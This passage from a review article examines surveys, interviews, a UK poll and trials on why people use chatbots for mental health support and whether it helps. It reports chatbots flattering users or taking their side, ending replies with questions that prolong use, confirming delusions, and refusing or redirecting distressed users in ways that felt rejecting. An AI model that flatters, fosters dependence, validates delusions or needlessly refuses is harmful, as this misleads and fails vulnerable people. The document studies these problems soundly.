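| Free or cheaper than professional help | 19.2% | 33.0% |
| Like talking to chatbots | 12.3% | 15.9% |
| Someone recommended it | 4.1% | 2.9% |

The paper's table of additional reasons lists cost at 64.7% among the public and anonymity at 66.7% among students. Those percentages don't match the numbers of people beside them (91 of 276 and 24 of 73), so the figures here come from the paper's text.

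In both groups, finding a chatbot easier to talk to than a person was a more common reason for using one than saving money. But the list of reasons didn't include waiting times, so this comparison may overstate how much people were drawn to chatbots rather than unable to get other care. Someone who had waited six months for care could only tick "always available" or write their own answer. Five people across the two groups wrote that they had no alternative.

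Most respondents had received professional care at some point. Among the students, 28.8% were in psychological treatment and another 28.8% had been in the past. Among the public, the shares were 42.2% and 39.9%. Most had not told their therapist about the chatbot, including 64% of the members of the public in treatment at the time and 83% of the students with current or past treatment. The figure for members of the public with past treatment was 88%, but this is hard to interpret. About nine in ten of the public sample had used chatbots this way for a year or less, so many former patients may have finished therapy before they started.

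The public were much more positive than the students. Among the public, 80% found the conversations rather or very helpful, compared with 53% of students, and 1.5% found them unhelpful, compared with 14% of students. About 45% of the public would probably or definitely recommend a chatbot for this purpose, compared with 18% of students. Negative experiences were uncommon in both groups (11% of the public and 4% of students) and mostly involved feeling misunderstood or noticing that the chatbot flattered them.

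Recruitment probably explains much of the difference in enthusiasm. People who answer a call for chatbot users are likely to be enthusiastic, and 43% of the public sample talked to a chatbot about their mental health at least weekly. The students signed up for course credit, and more than two-thirds of the users among them rarely had such conversations. Bernaerts and colleagues suggest another explanation, that psychology students may place more value on professional support. The students may still be closer to ordinary occasional users, who don't feel strongly enough about ChatGPT to answer an advertisement.

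The survey also used six questions to measure "digital working alliance", a person's sense that they and the program are working together. Students and members of the public who felt this more strongly tended to use chatbots more often, but the correlations were modest (0.36 for students and 0.26 for the public, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The feeling may lead people to use chatbots more often, or frequent use may strengthen the feeling.

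### Habit

More than a third of the Belgian public and over a quarter of the students said they turned to a chatbot because they already used one for everything. Someone asking ChatGPT about a tax form may go on to describe a quarrel without ever deciding to seek support. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum on AI companionship, which found that people tended to come across emotional support in ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini rather than look for it.

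Australian data fit this account. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice*, 35.6% of those who had discussed their mental health with AI used AI at least daily for some purpose, compared with 10.7% of everyone else. Heavy users have more chances to bring up a personal problem, but they are also younger and more comfortable with the technology, so habit may not explain the whole gap.

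Using a chatbot can also change whom people prefer to talk to. In two of their experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk to an AI or a person for five minutes. Those who got the AI became more willing to choose an AI afterwards, even if they had asked for a human. The team also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people had short daily conversations with a chatbot. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

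A person's reason for starting to use a chatbot may differ from their reason for continuing. Suppose someone starts using ChatGPT in January because the waiting list for a clinic is long, and by June they prefer it. If the clinic then offers them a place, they may turn it down, even though they would not have started using ChatGPT if they had been offered a place in January. If someone asked them in June why they use a chatbot, they might not mention the waiting list.

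### Former users of Ash

*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports what 393 Ash users did after it left the British market in January 2026. General-purpose AI was the most common choice, named by 157 of the 389 people who answered the question (40.4%). Friends, family or a partner came next (33.7%), and 30.1% said they had sought no support since. Fewer had turned to a private therapist or counsellor (16.5%) or to the National Health Service (NHS) (14.9%).

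The 157 could pick up to three reasons for choosing general-purpose AI:

- instant access (78.3%)
- free or low cost (73.9%)
- easier than NHS or human support (33.1%)
- more private (19.1%)
- more helpful than the alternatives (18.5%)
- not wanting something "medical" (7.0%)

The researchers conclude that these people chose a chatbot because their options were limited, not because they preferred it. Some of the written answers support this. Of the 272 the team analysed, 12 expressed a wish for human support that the person couldn't afford or reach, and 8 mentioned barriers in the NHS. But instant access is again an ambiguous reason, since it could reflect either limited options or a preference, and a low price can attract someone who could have paid for human support.

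Former Ash users are also far from typical. All of them had already chosen to talk to an AI about their feelings, so the group largely excluded people who would have gone to a therapist first. Ash was free and they were looking for a replacement, so they naturally wanted another program that was free and instant. A low rating for helpfulness may reflect a comparison with Ash as much as with a therapist.

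Only 5.3% of the 7,415 people invited took part. Participants had used Ash for a median of ten sessions, compared with two for those who didn't take part. Most of the researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company has an interest in showing that people went to general-purpose chatbots because they had no better option, since that strengthens the case for letting Ash return.

### What stated reasons leave out

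How common a reason appears can depend on whether the survey lists it, because people seldom write in a missing answer. In the American survey of people with recent mental health problems, about 126 of 202 respondents (62%) ticked the option about not burdening others. The Belgian survey had no such option, and only six of 349 people (2%) wrote it in. The Americans were probably more unwell, and some Belgians may have ticked "easier to talk to than a real person" instead, but neither difference could plausibly explain so large a gap. The Ash survey also had no options about burden or judgement, which partly explains why cost and speed stand out in its results.

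When people can choose several reasons, the percentage who choose each one is also a poor measure of how much it mattered. The wish not to burden anyone was the most common reason in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, but only 17.8% called it their main one. Similarly, someone who ticks "free" along with four other reasons may be agreeing that ChatGPT is free without having chosen it for that reason.

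A reason for choosing a chatbot may be honest and important without being the deciding one. Someone who says therapy is too expensive might still not go if it became free, because they also dread talking about themselves. None of these surveys tested what users would do if care were free and prompt.

The Australian study asked 82 people who had used both AI and a professional for their mental health which they would want "in an ideal world". Just over half (52.4%) wanted both, 26.8% wanted only professionals and 19.5% wanted only AI. At least half of the same people had given AI the strongest possible preference for cost and for ease of access, but they generally preferred professionals for trust, emotional support and the quality of information. Nearly three-quarters still wanted AI in an ideal world, which suggests that price and convenience were not the only reasons they used it. However,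 the question didn't define an ideal world, and some people may not have imagined a therapist who was free and could see them that day.

### How to separate obstacles from attractions

A better test would change people's access to care and observe what they do. Researchers could recruit 1,000 distressed adults, including some who have never asked for professional help, and offer a random half of them free counselling within a week. The other half would keep their existing access. Both groups would record when they talked about their mental health and whether they talked to a chatbot or a person.

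Suppose that 40% of the second group used a chatbot this way in the first month, compared with 25% of those who received the offer. Obstacles would then seem to explain about 15 of the 40 percentage points. The other 25 would be people who would have used a chatbot even if counselling had been free and prompt. People who turned down the counselling and kept using ChatGPT would be the clearest cases of attraction or habit.

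Counselling might also reduce chatbot use simply by making people feel better. To limit this problem, the researchers could focus on the first two weeks, before treatment has had much time to work, and compare days when people in the two groups felt equally bad.

Weekly appointments don't help someone who wants support at 3 a.m., so a third group could get free access to human counsellors who answer anonymous text messages at any hour. If chatbot use fell much more in this group than among people with weekly appointments, the likely reason would be availability or anonymity. If it hardly fell, users probably value not talking to a person.

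A cheaper test could compare chatbot use just before and just after age 26, when many young Americans lose coverage under a parent's health insurance. Their attitudes to therapists and chatbots are unlikely to change suddenly on that birthday, so a jump in use just after it would suggest that obstacles to getting therapy lead some people to chatbots. Because only some people lose coverage at that age, the survey would need thousands of respondents close to 26, far more than the KFF or RAND surveys had.

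## What people discuss and how they describe the experience

People bring much the same problems to chatbots that they might bring to a friend, a therapist or a search engine, including anxiety, low mood, breakups, quarrels and grief. They also ask whether what they feel is normal. Most who have described the experience to researchers felt relieved or understood at least some of the time. Many also found the replies generic or flattering, or found that the chatbot lost track of what they had told it, and some would not rely on one in a crisis.

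Much of this evidence comes from small groups of willing users, so it can show what kinds of experience exist but not how common they are. If 10% of users have had an experience, interviews with 20 randomly chosen users have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% have had it, the chance falls to 33%, so interviewers can easily miss a rare harm.

### Subjects and roles

Luo and colleagues asked 270 regular users what they had wanted from ChatGPT and sorted the answers into seven purposes. Three resembled clinical care: easing symptoms, getting a diagnosis or checking whether a reaction was normal, and learning about disorders or where to find treatment. The other four were help with relationships, company or a place to vent, self-improvement, and difficult personal decisions. One woman listed her symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Another felt she had talked to her friends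 too much about her breakup and asked ChatGPT how to improve her mood.

Patients already seeking treatment may bring more serious problems. Of the 100 patients at the German clinic who described their use to Diel and colleagues, 17 mentioned acute distress or suicidal thoughts, and 16 mentioned working through complicated situations such as conflicts with other people. Others asked for information or help with everyday tasks.

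Users also give the chatbot different roles. Some use it as a journal. A British woman interviewed for *A Conditional Companion*, who felt unwell after giving birth, said she wanted to get her feelings out rather than find a solution. Another interviewee used ChatGPT for information and had begun asking it for advice before trying Google. Users interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of what happens when chatbots refuse to continue such conversations, mentioned companionship, psychotherapy, interpersonal advice and life coaching.

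A chatbot can also play a role, which a journal or search engine cannot do. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) describes a woman in China who had broken off contact with her family. She asked ChatGPT to play her father and to respond to her request for forgiveness, a conversation she knew she could never have with him. A British teenager going through a breakup had it speak as several fictional characters, some cynical and some optimistic.

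Users differ on how well chatbots play the role of therapist. Some of Luo's respondents felt they were dealing with a professional, while one who asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist got answers that were "really general and obvious". In the survey for *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, people whose chatbot more often behaved like a human therapist tended to rely on it more (a correlation of 0.33). Therapist-like replies may encourage reliance, or people who already rely on a chatbot may ask it to behave that way.

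People mostly use ChatGPT for these conversations. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* surveyed 354 users, of whom 74.3% had used ChatGPT for emotional support, 19.5% had used Gemini and 7.9% had used Copilot. More than a quarter had used several products.

### How an exchange unfolds

People often start by describing a problem to the chatbot, then come to see it differently, and then get advice. The 20 people interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* described each of these steps. They valued typing at their own speed, rewriting sentences and leaving out subjects they didn't want to discuss. Some told the chatbot more than they would tell a clinician. One man had held things back from his therapist, and another thought sexual anxiety would be too embarrassing to raise with a counsellor or doctor but could discuss it with Copilot.

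The chatbot then offers another way to see the person's situation. A man who cared part-time for his mother felt that he was wasting his life, and ChatGPT's replies reminded him of what he was doing for her. This resembles cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a therapist helps a patient notice an unhelpful thought, check it against the facts and consider alternatives.

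Chatbots usually give advice as a list or a set of steps. When one interviewee was worried about work, the chatbot first asked whether he had spoken to anyone else, then suggested that he might talk to his manager. Users who dislike the advice can ask for something different. The researchers call this an "illusion of control", because a distressed person may steer away from the subject that most needs attention. A therapist can judge when to return to it.

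Chatbots can also suggest steps too soon or keep conversations going too long. A participant in the study by Siddals and colleagues complained that chatbots "always jump to the solution" before he felt heard. Some British users found long replies overwhelming. Americans interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* had trouble ending conversations because replies often finished with another question. One woman thought that going over every conversation and situation with a chatbot encouraged her to overthink things she might otherwise have got over sooner.

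### What early users liked and disliked

In the best-known early interviews, Siddals and colleagues spoke to 19 people in eight countries between January and March 2024. Most used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, and several used ChatGPT. They said they felt safe and understood, got useful guidance (especially about relationships), and enjoyed the conversation itself. Some called the effect life-changing, but one man had tried more than 50 times and found that the chatbot didn't help when his emotions were most intense.

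Siddals's team recruited participants in a way that favoured enthusiasts. Some came from chatbot forums, none were paid, and all had to have had at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more. Siddals, who did most of the analysis, had also had good experiences building and using such chatbots. The interviews are still a valuable early record of what people could get from a chatbot that wrote its own replies, including things scripted programs could not offer, such as role-play.

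Luo and colleagues' survey followed in April 2024 and reached more people, with a wider range of opinions. They screened 4,387 people on Prolific and invited the 384 who reported using both ChatGPT and AI for emotional support. Of the 334 who completed the questionnaire, 64 failed a check, mostly because they misunderstood what emotional and mental health support meant. The remaining 270 lived in 29 countries, but 103 were in South Africa and only nine in the United States. Their average age was 30, and 27% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder.

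The study describes its participants as regular users, but 36% used ChatGPT for support less than once a month and 38% a couple of times a month. About a quarter did so at least weekly. Only one person rated it "not helpful at all", which is unsurprising in a sample of repeat users.

Their written answers were more mixed. During the conversation, some people felt safe and connected, others felt awkward or embarrassed, and some were sceptical but curious. Afterwards, many felt relieved, calmer or grateful, while others felt disappointed or lonelier. One woman "felt like a loser" for talking to a program that could not feel anything. Luo and colleagues point out the paradox that a chatbot lets people avoid the shame of asking a human for help, but some then feel ashamed of having asked a chatbot.

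Respondents gave closely matching reasons for finding ChatGPT helpful and unhelpful.

| Aspect | Why some found it helpful | Why some found it unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Quick, detailed and practical | Generic, repetitive or excessive |
| Emotional response | Validating and caring | Cold, without real understanding |
| Professionalism | Like a professional helper | Rigid, or quick to send users to a doctor |

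Users also found it helpful that they could say anything without burdening someone. Some noticed changes in their mood, behaviour or relationships afterwards. One man whose father had died opened up more because the replies seemed to come from someone who cared, even though he knew no person had written them.

Users could react very differently to the same reply, which an average helpfulness rating would not show. One man found ChatGPT useless when it only told him to visit a doctor, and a woman found similar advice cold and "official". But one of the British interviewees, who had told a chatbot that she was very low, found its suggestion to call her doctor "very helpful".

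These answers describe ChatGPT as it was in April 2024. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then, and Luo's team warns that the company's rules for sensitive subjects also change quickly. The coldness some respondents described may be less common in newer versions.

### Complaints that outlasted the early models

Several complaints from 2024 still appear in the newest research. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, published in November 2026, reports which of 15 chatbot behaviours its American respondents had encountered. Warmth, coping plans, help with organising thoughts, new ways of seeing a problem and suggestions to seek help were each familiar to at least 85%. But 81.2% had also encountered generic or repetitive replies, and 73.8% had encountered flattery or excessive agreement. These figures include people who encountered the behaviour only rarely, so they don't mean that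 most replies were generic or flattering.

Generic replies can make people feel that nobody has understood them. Users in several studies also missed a human presence, even when they found the content of a reply useful. One of the British interviewees thought a chatbot could not give proper emotional support "because it can't see emotions". Another always felt neutral after using ChatGPT. It gave her the information, but she had to change how she felt herself.

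Chatbots that forget earlier conversations also frustrate people who use them repeatedly. A British man in the study by Siddals and colleagues saw no point in describing his day if the chatbot never built up a picture of his life. More than two years later, a respondent to the American survey still felt worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. Some users in *A Conditional Companion* liked being able to continue an earlier conversation but wanted to choose what the chatbot remembered.

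Flattery is harder to judge than forgetting because people may enjoy it at the time. In 2024, a participant in the study by Siddals and colleagues complained that a chatbot would "relentlessly support you and take your side". Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* called this "glazing", and many wrote standing instructions against it. Some asked for both sides of an argument but had to keep correcting the chatbot when it went back to agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update after users reported excessive validation.

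Respondents to the 2026 American survey rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important of seven qualities in a reply, averaging 4.46 out of 5. Emotional warmth came last at 3.99, below respectful disagreement at 4.21. Even warmth scored high, so people still seem to want it. They may prefer honesty when filling in a survey but comfort when they are upset. One woman in *Engagement-Optimized Care* knew that the chatbot would tell her she was right whatever she wrote, but still thought it could have drawn her in if she had been less well.

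Refusals caused some of the strongest reactions in the early interviews. Most of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed had run into safety measures, such as a scripted warning or advice to contact a professional. A Czech woman with depression explained that calling a crisis line hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept sending her back to professionals. Another user felt rejected after showing strong emotion. None of the 19 interviewees reported dangerous advice, so these refusals were the closest thing to harm that the study recorded. However, the study was too small to show how often chatbots give dangerous advice.

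### Where users draw the line

The 20 participants in *A Conditional Companion* had thought carefully about what a chatbot should not do. They were aged 21 to 62, and 16 of them used a chatbot at least once a day. Their diagnoses included depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers excluded people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and some related conditions, so the interviews don't show what people with those conditions think a chatbot should not do.

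Participants thought a chatbot was suitable for everyday worries, loneliness and intrusive thoughts, but not for a crisis or severe trauma. One woman said she would call her doctor if she were actively suicidal. A teacher said ChatGPT would not be the answer after something like the sudden death of a pupil. Participants also preferred people for help with complicated social situations, and preferred a therapist who could get to know them over months and return to a painful subject at the right time.

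These limits partly describe what people expect to do, and they may act differently in practice. The woman who said she would call her doctor was imagining a suicidal crisis, but some of the German patients had turned to a chatbot during a real one, including a person who was planning a suicide attempt and wanted "someone to talk to". In the American survey for *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 56.9% often or very often used AI to get through moments of intense distress. The samples differ too much to show that people go beyond the limits they set, but a stated limit is not a reliable safeguard.

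Users also disagree about whether chatbots can help with social problems. Some British participants thought these problems needed a human brain, but many of Luo's respondents asked for relationship advice, and people whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed especially valued such advice. One man said a chatbot had helped him understand his husband's behaviour and respond better. The chatbot had only his account of the quarrel, however.

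### From practical tool to confidant

*Engagement-Optimized Care* followed Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, tracking their use over six months. It combined 18 initial interviews, a four-week diary, focus groups with seven participants and final interviews with eight.

Most participants first used a chatbot for work or school tasks, then gradually began using it to discuss relationships, vent and get advice on coping. The researchers call this change "relational drift". Participants often didn't notice it, and one realised it had happened only after wondering why a conversation with the chatbot had been so upsetting. The evidence for this drift comes mainly from participants' memories, because they all already used a chatbot for emotional support when the study began. The diaries are better evidence of established habits. In them, participants recorded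 sessions lasting from 15 minutes to four hours, and some kept the chat open while they cooked or worked.

Participants' relationships with chatbots developed very differently. One man developed a romantic relationship with a persona he had created on ChatGPT. He knew she wasn't real but still felt his heart rate rise when they talked. After OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o, he felt that the persona had been "lobotomized", and he could not fully recreate her on another platform. He noticed something like withdrawal when he cut down his use. Another participant stopped enjoying some character chatbots once she learned how their goodbyes could keep people talking. A third found that the chatbot's questions made her "spiral worse", and talking with her therapist later resolved the problem.

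The researchers argue that product design explains much of this reliance. People turn to chatbots because other help is expensive, unavailable or embarrassing to ask for. Human-like language, constant validation and questions at the end of replies then make it hard to leave, while the company benefits from continued use. Many users understand the risks but carry on because they would otherwise lose their easiest source of support. The researchers conclude that warnings won't solve the problem and that companies should be responsible for the design. They recommend natural stopping points, a change of approach when conversations become long or repetitive, and treating flattery as a safety failure.

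Participants' accounts support part of this argument. Several people independently described replies that kept the conversation going after they wanted to stop. But users can't know why a chatbot does this. A closing question may be meant to increase use, or it may just make the reply more helpful, and therapists ask questions too. The researchers accept that flattery may result from training rather than a deliberate decision. The financial incentive is also less direct for subscribers than claimed. Someone who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue whether they chat for 15 minutes or four hours, although they may be less likely to cancel if they feel attached.

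The team states that it began with the view that existing rules for AI are inadequate. The sample may also include unusually reflective users, and keeping a diary could have made them more aware of their habits. The study is good evidence that some people come to rely on chatbots in ways they dislike, but it can't separate the effects of the chatbots' design from those of loneliness, distress or a lack of other help.

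### What users believe happens to their words

People often tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, with only a vague idea of where that information goes. In August and September 2024, researchers at Duke University interviewed 21 Americans for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. They left the word "privacy" out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it. Five of the 21 had used only Replika, Pi or Snapchat's My AI, so the interviews cover more than products like ChatGPT.

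Of the 21 participants, 17 had only a vague notion of how companies stored or used their conversations. Seven, or a third, wrongly believed that their chats had the same legal protection as a visit to a therapist. They assumed that chatbots were covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an American law that requires health care providers and insurers to protect patients' information. One woman had signed confidentiality forms with her therapists and supposed that ChatGPT's terms of use contained a similar agreement. Even if the sample were random, the true share of users with this mistaken belief could be from about 15% to 57%.

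Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see what they had written, and five were concerned about hacking. Others saw little danger in emotional disclosures and were more careful with financial details. The researchers use the term "intangible vulnerability" for people's tendency to underestimate the risk of revealing feelings because the possible harm is harder to picture than the theft of a card number. That harm can also be harder to reverse than card theft, for example if an employer learns that someone has had suicidal thoughts.

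About half the participants (10) tried to protect their privacy. Most of them left out names and dates or disguised their stories. One woman asked for a story about a 65-year-old character in a book and then discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. Four people used technical measures, such as opting out of having their messages used for training or connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address. But a VPN doesn't hide the identity of someone who has logged in, and an invented character offers little protection if the account carries the user's real name.

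The other 11 took no precautions. Some trusted the company, and five thought any effort would be pointless. Five hoped their conversations would help improve the technology for other people, and seven cared more about immediate relief than possible future harm. Thirteen of the 21 participants had never read a privacy policy. Nine wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health and offer extra privacy, for example by asking whether to continue or deleting the chat afterwards.

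Knowing more about companies' data practices does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, some participants who understood these practices were not very worried, and others worried without knowing much about them. Several chose Claude for personal subjects because of the privacy protections Anthropic advertised at the time, and some used temporary chats. All of them still depended on the companies' settings and on promises they could not check. American courts can also order companies to hand over chatbot conversations.

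### Differences between conditions

How people use chatbots and feel about them seems to vary with their mental health condition. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, collected English-language posts from six social media platforms between January 2023 and September 2025. They used a language model to identify the chatbot, the condition, the writer's opinion and the kind of help or harm described. The final analysis covered about 38,000 posts.

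Someone who mentions a condition in a post may not have it, and could be a relative, a clinician or someone commenting on the news. Two researchers checked a sample of 100 posts and found the software's labels highly reliable, but this check can't confirm anyone's diagnosis. The study is better evidence of how people talk about chatbots and each condition than of how patients fare.

Posts that mentioned attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were the most favourable, with an average score of 0.72 on a scale where positive numbers mean approval. Autism was next at 0.56, depression and anxiety each scored about 0.36, and schizophrenia scored −0.57. The link between condition and opinion was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so opinions also varied a lot among posts about the same condition, although Li and colleagues call the link strong.

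The kind of help people described may explain some of these differences. Posts about ADHD mostly described practical support, such as organising thoughts and managing routines, and mentioned emotional support less often than other posts. Someone who asks a chatbot to break a chore into small steps can see immediately whether the answer works. Posts about autism also described practical help, along with feedback and questions of identity. Posts about depression more often concerned comfort and information, whose value is harder to judge immediately.

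Posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder more often described psychological harm or expressed doubt that chatbots could handle clinical problems. Some were about chatbot replies that seemed to confirm delusions. News reports about such cases may have prompted many of these posts, so the negative score doesn't show how most people with schizophrenia experience ChatGPT.

Posts about anxiety were more likely than others to mention calmness, but also reliance and unhealthy patterns of use. Li and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can feed a cycle of reassurance. Someone who fears that a friend is angry may feel better when ChatGPT replies that this is unlikely, then begin to doubt again and ask the same question an hour later. The chatbot will keep answering after a friend would probably have grown tired of the question.

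## Whether people who feel helped are helped

Most people who use chatbots for their mental health say the chatbots help, but many professionals doubt it. Both can be right, because user surveys mostly measure whether people feel helped, and people can feel helped without getting better. In RAND's two youth surveys, more than nine in ten users rated the advice helpful. When BACP surveyed nearly 3,000 British therapists, 28% had heard clients describe unhelpful therapy guidance from AI. These results don't conflict, because the 28% is a share of therapists, not clients.

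Randomised trials are a better guide to benefit. So far they suggest that a general-purpose chatbot may ease depression slightly over a few weeks, but this evidence comes mainly from one small trial. A much larger trial found no lasting gain from a single conversation about a personal problem.

### Why satisfaction can differ from benefit

Surveys of current users leave out people who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped. Suppose 100 people try ChatGPT for support and half find it useful. If 40 of the satisfied people carry on but only 5 of the others do, a survey of current users will find that 89% (40 of 45) are satisfied. Luo and colleagues studied regular users, so their sample has this problem. The problem should be smaller in RAND's surveys, which counted anyone who had ever asked a chatbot for advice, although people may forget a single disappointing chat.

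Distress also often eases by itself. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so they are likely to feel better a few weeks later whatever they do. A woman who can't sleep after a quarrel will probably sleep better by the weekend, and she may credit ChatGPT. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports a trial in which the average depression score of 949 participants fell by 25%. The fall did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot, but loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group. The researchers suggest that the study's daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

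Even a large improvement is weak evidence without a comparison group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms who used a purpose-built chatbot. Their depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, but nobody can tell how many of them would have improved without the chatbot.

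People like agreeable replies whether or not the replies help them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. When participants could choose a style of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their social lives and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. People affected in this way might well still say in a survey that the chatbot helped them.

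Users also can't compare a chat with the help they didn't seek. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. A student in the chatbot group would have known that Sam cheered them up, but not that texting a stranger would have done more for their loneliness. Sam was a custom chatbot. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, also points out that AI might be more valuable to isolated people than to students, who have many chances to meet others.

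### What raters miss in a supportive reply

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the user, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the user's view of what went wrong and who is to blame. If a woman described a quarrel with her partner, "it makes sense that you're upset" would soothe, "he may have been worried about work" would reframe, and "he was being selfish" would endorse. He may have been selfish, but the chatbot has heard only her side.

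In one study, GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice, replying to each three times: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. Compared with the uninstructed replies, the therapist replies reframed more and endorsed modestly less (0.10 standard deviations), while the friend replies reframed less and endorsed modestly more (0.21). Venting posts also received more endorsement than posts seeking advice, so people who only want to vent may be less likely to hear another point of view.

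Next, 94 American adults judged 90 of the replies without knowing that an AI had written them. They rated the three styles about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also often missed endorsement, even though they were asked to look for it. By majority vote, they spotted 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified (60%, with a confidence interval from 42% to 75%). A high helpfulness rating is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot did more than take the user's side.

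Endorsement is hard for professionals to judge too. The two trained raters agreed only moderately about it (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.80 for soothing. The other raters read replies to strangers, and people might judge replies about their own quarrels differently. Chi and colleagues studied only first replies and did not test whether endorsement makes anyone feel worse later.

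### The Mental Health UK poll

The best-known British figures on benefit and harm come from a poll of 2,000 adults aged 16 and over, which Censuswide carried out for the charity Mental Health UK between 27 October and 3 November 2025. Censuswide describes the sample as nationally representative, but the charity doesn't explain how respondents were recruited.

In the poll, 37% said they had used a chatbot, regularly or occasionally, to support their mental health or wellbeing. Use was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (64%) and much lower among those aged 55 and over (15%). More men (42%) than women (33%) had done so. Two-thirds of users had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 29% to purpose-built ones such as Wysa. The charity reports these effects among users:

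| Reported effect | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Found chatbots very or somewhat beneficial | 66% |
| Felt less alone | 27% |
| Managed difficult feelings | 24% |
| Got useful information about managing suicidal thoughts | 21% |
| Avoided a potential mental health crisis | 20% |
| Had symptoms of psychosis triggered or worsened | 11% |
| Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Felt more anxious or depressed | 11% |
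| Had self-harm or suicidal thoughts triggered | 9% |

Far more people called chatbots beneficial than reported any single benefit. This may mean that different people benefited in different ways, or that many had only a general impression that they were helped. The harms can't be attributed to general-purpose chatbots alone, because the figures include people who used purpose-built ones.

### What a self-reported cause is worth

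Some of these answers describe events, while others are judgements about causes. Users can see for themselves that a chatbot has given them alarming information about suicide. They can't see whether it triggered their psychosis, because the symptoms might have come anyway. Someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to ChatGPT through the night because of the illness. The 20% who say they avoided a crisis also can't know that one was coming. Anyone who dismisses the reported harms for this reason should be equally sceptical of the reported benefits.

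The figure for psychosis is also surprisingly high. If 11% of the 37% were affected, that would be about 4% of British adults, or more than two million people. Far fewer people have a psychotic illness in any given year, so many respondents must have meant something milder, misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. The poll gave "hallucinations" as an example of a symptom, and people also use that word for false statements by chatbots.

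A small number of bogus respondents could have produced most of this result. About 740 people in the sample had used a chatbot, so the 11% who reported psychosis were about 81 people. If 4% of the whole sample (80 people) had answered yes to everything, they would all have counted as users and could account for nearly every report of psychosis. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots may give 30% to 50% of the answers in online surveys that don't verify identities. There is no sign that bogus answers were that common here, but a much smaller share would be enough to produce this result.

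The poll could also have missed real cases, because people with a delusion don't recognise it as one and might report that ChatGPT had helped them make a great discovery. The 11% is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a poor estimate of how often chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The Sentio survey's 9% doesn't confirm the 11%, because it counts people who reported harm or an inappropriate response, which is a much broader category.

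### A randomised trial with a ChatGPT group

When people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not, natural recovery should be about equal in every group, so a difference in symptoms at the end is more likely to be due to the chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) reports a three-week trial of this kind. It recruited 185 English-speaking adults through online advertisements and a wellbeing app, and analysed 147. Their average age was 38, and 73% were women. People in psychiatric treatment could not take part.

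One group of 44 was asked to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people set a goal and find a small step towards it. Another 60 were asked to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, each lasting at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them. The 43 in the control group received nothing and were told not to use a chatbot for psychological help. The table shows how much more each chatbot group changed than the control group, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean a larger fall.

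| Outcome | ChatGPT | ChatMind |
|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms (PHQ-9) | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS) | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | +0.20 | +0.12 |

Only the differences in depression symptoms were statistically significant. Scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale from 0 to 27, fell by about 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no intervention. That is less than the 3.3 points Kuta gives as the smallest change that matters clinically. But the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.6 points, so the true effect could be negligible or large enough to matter.

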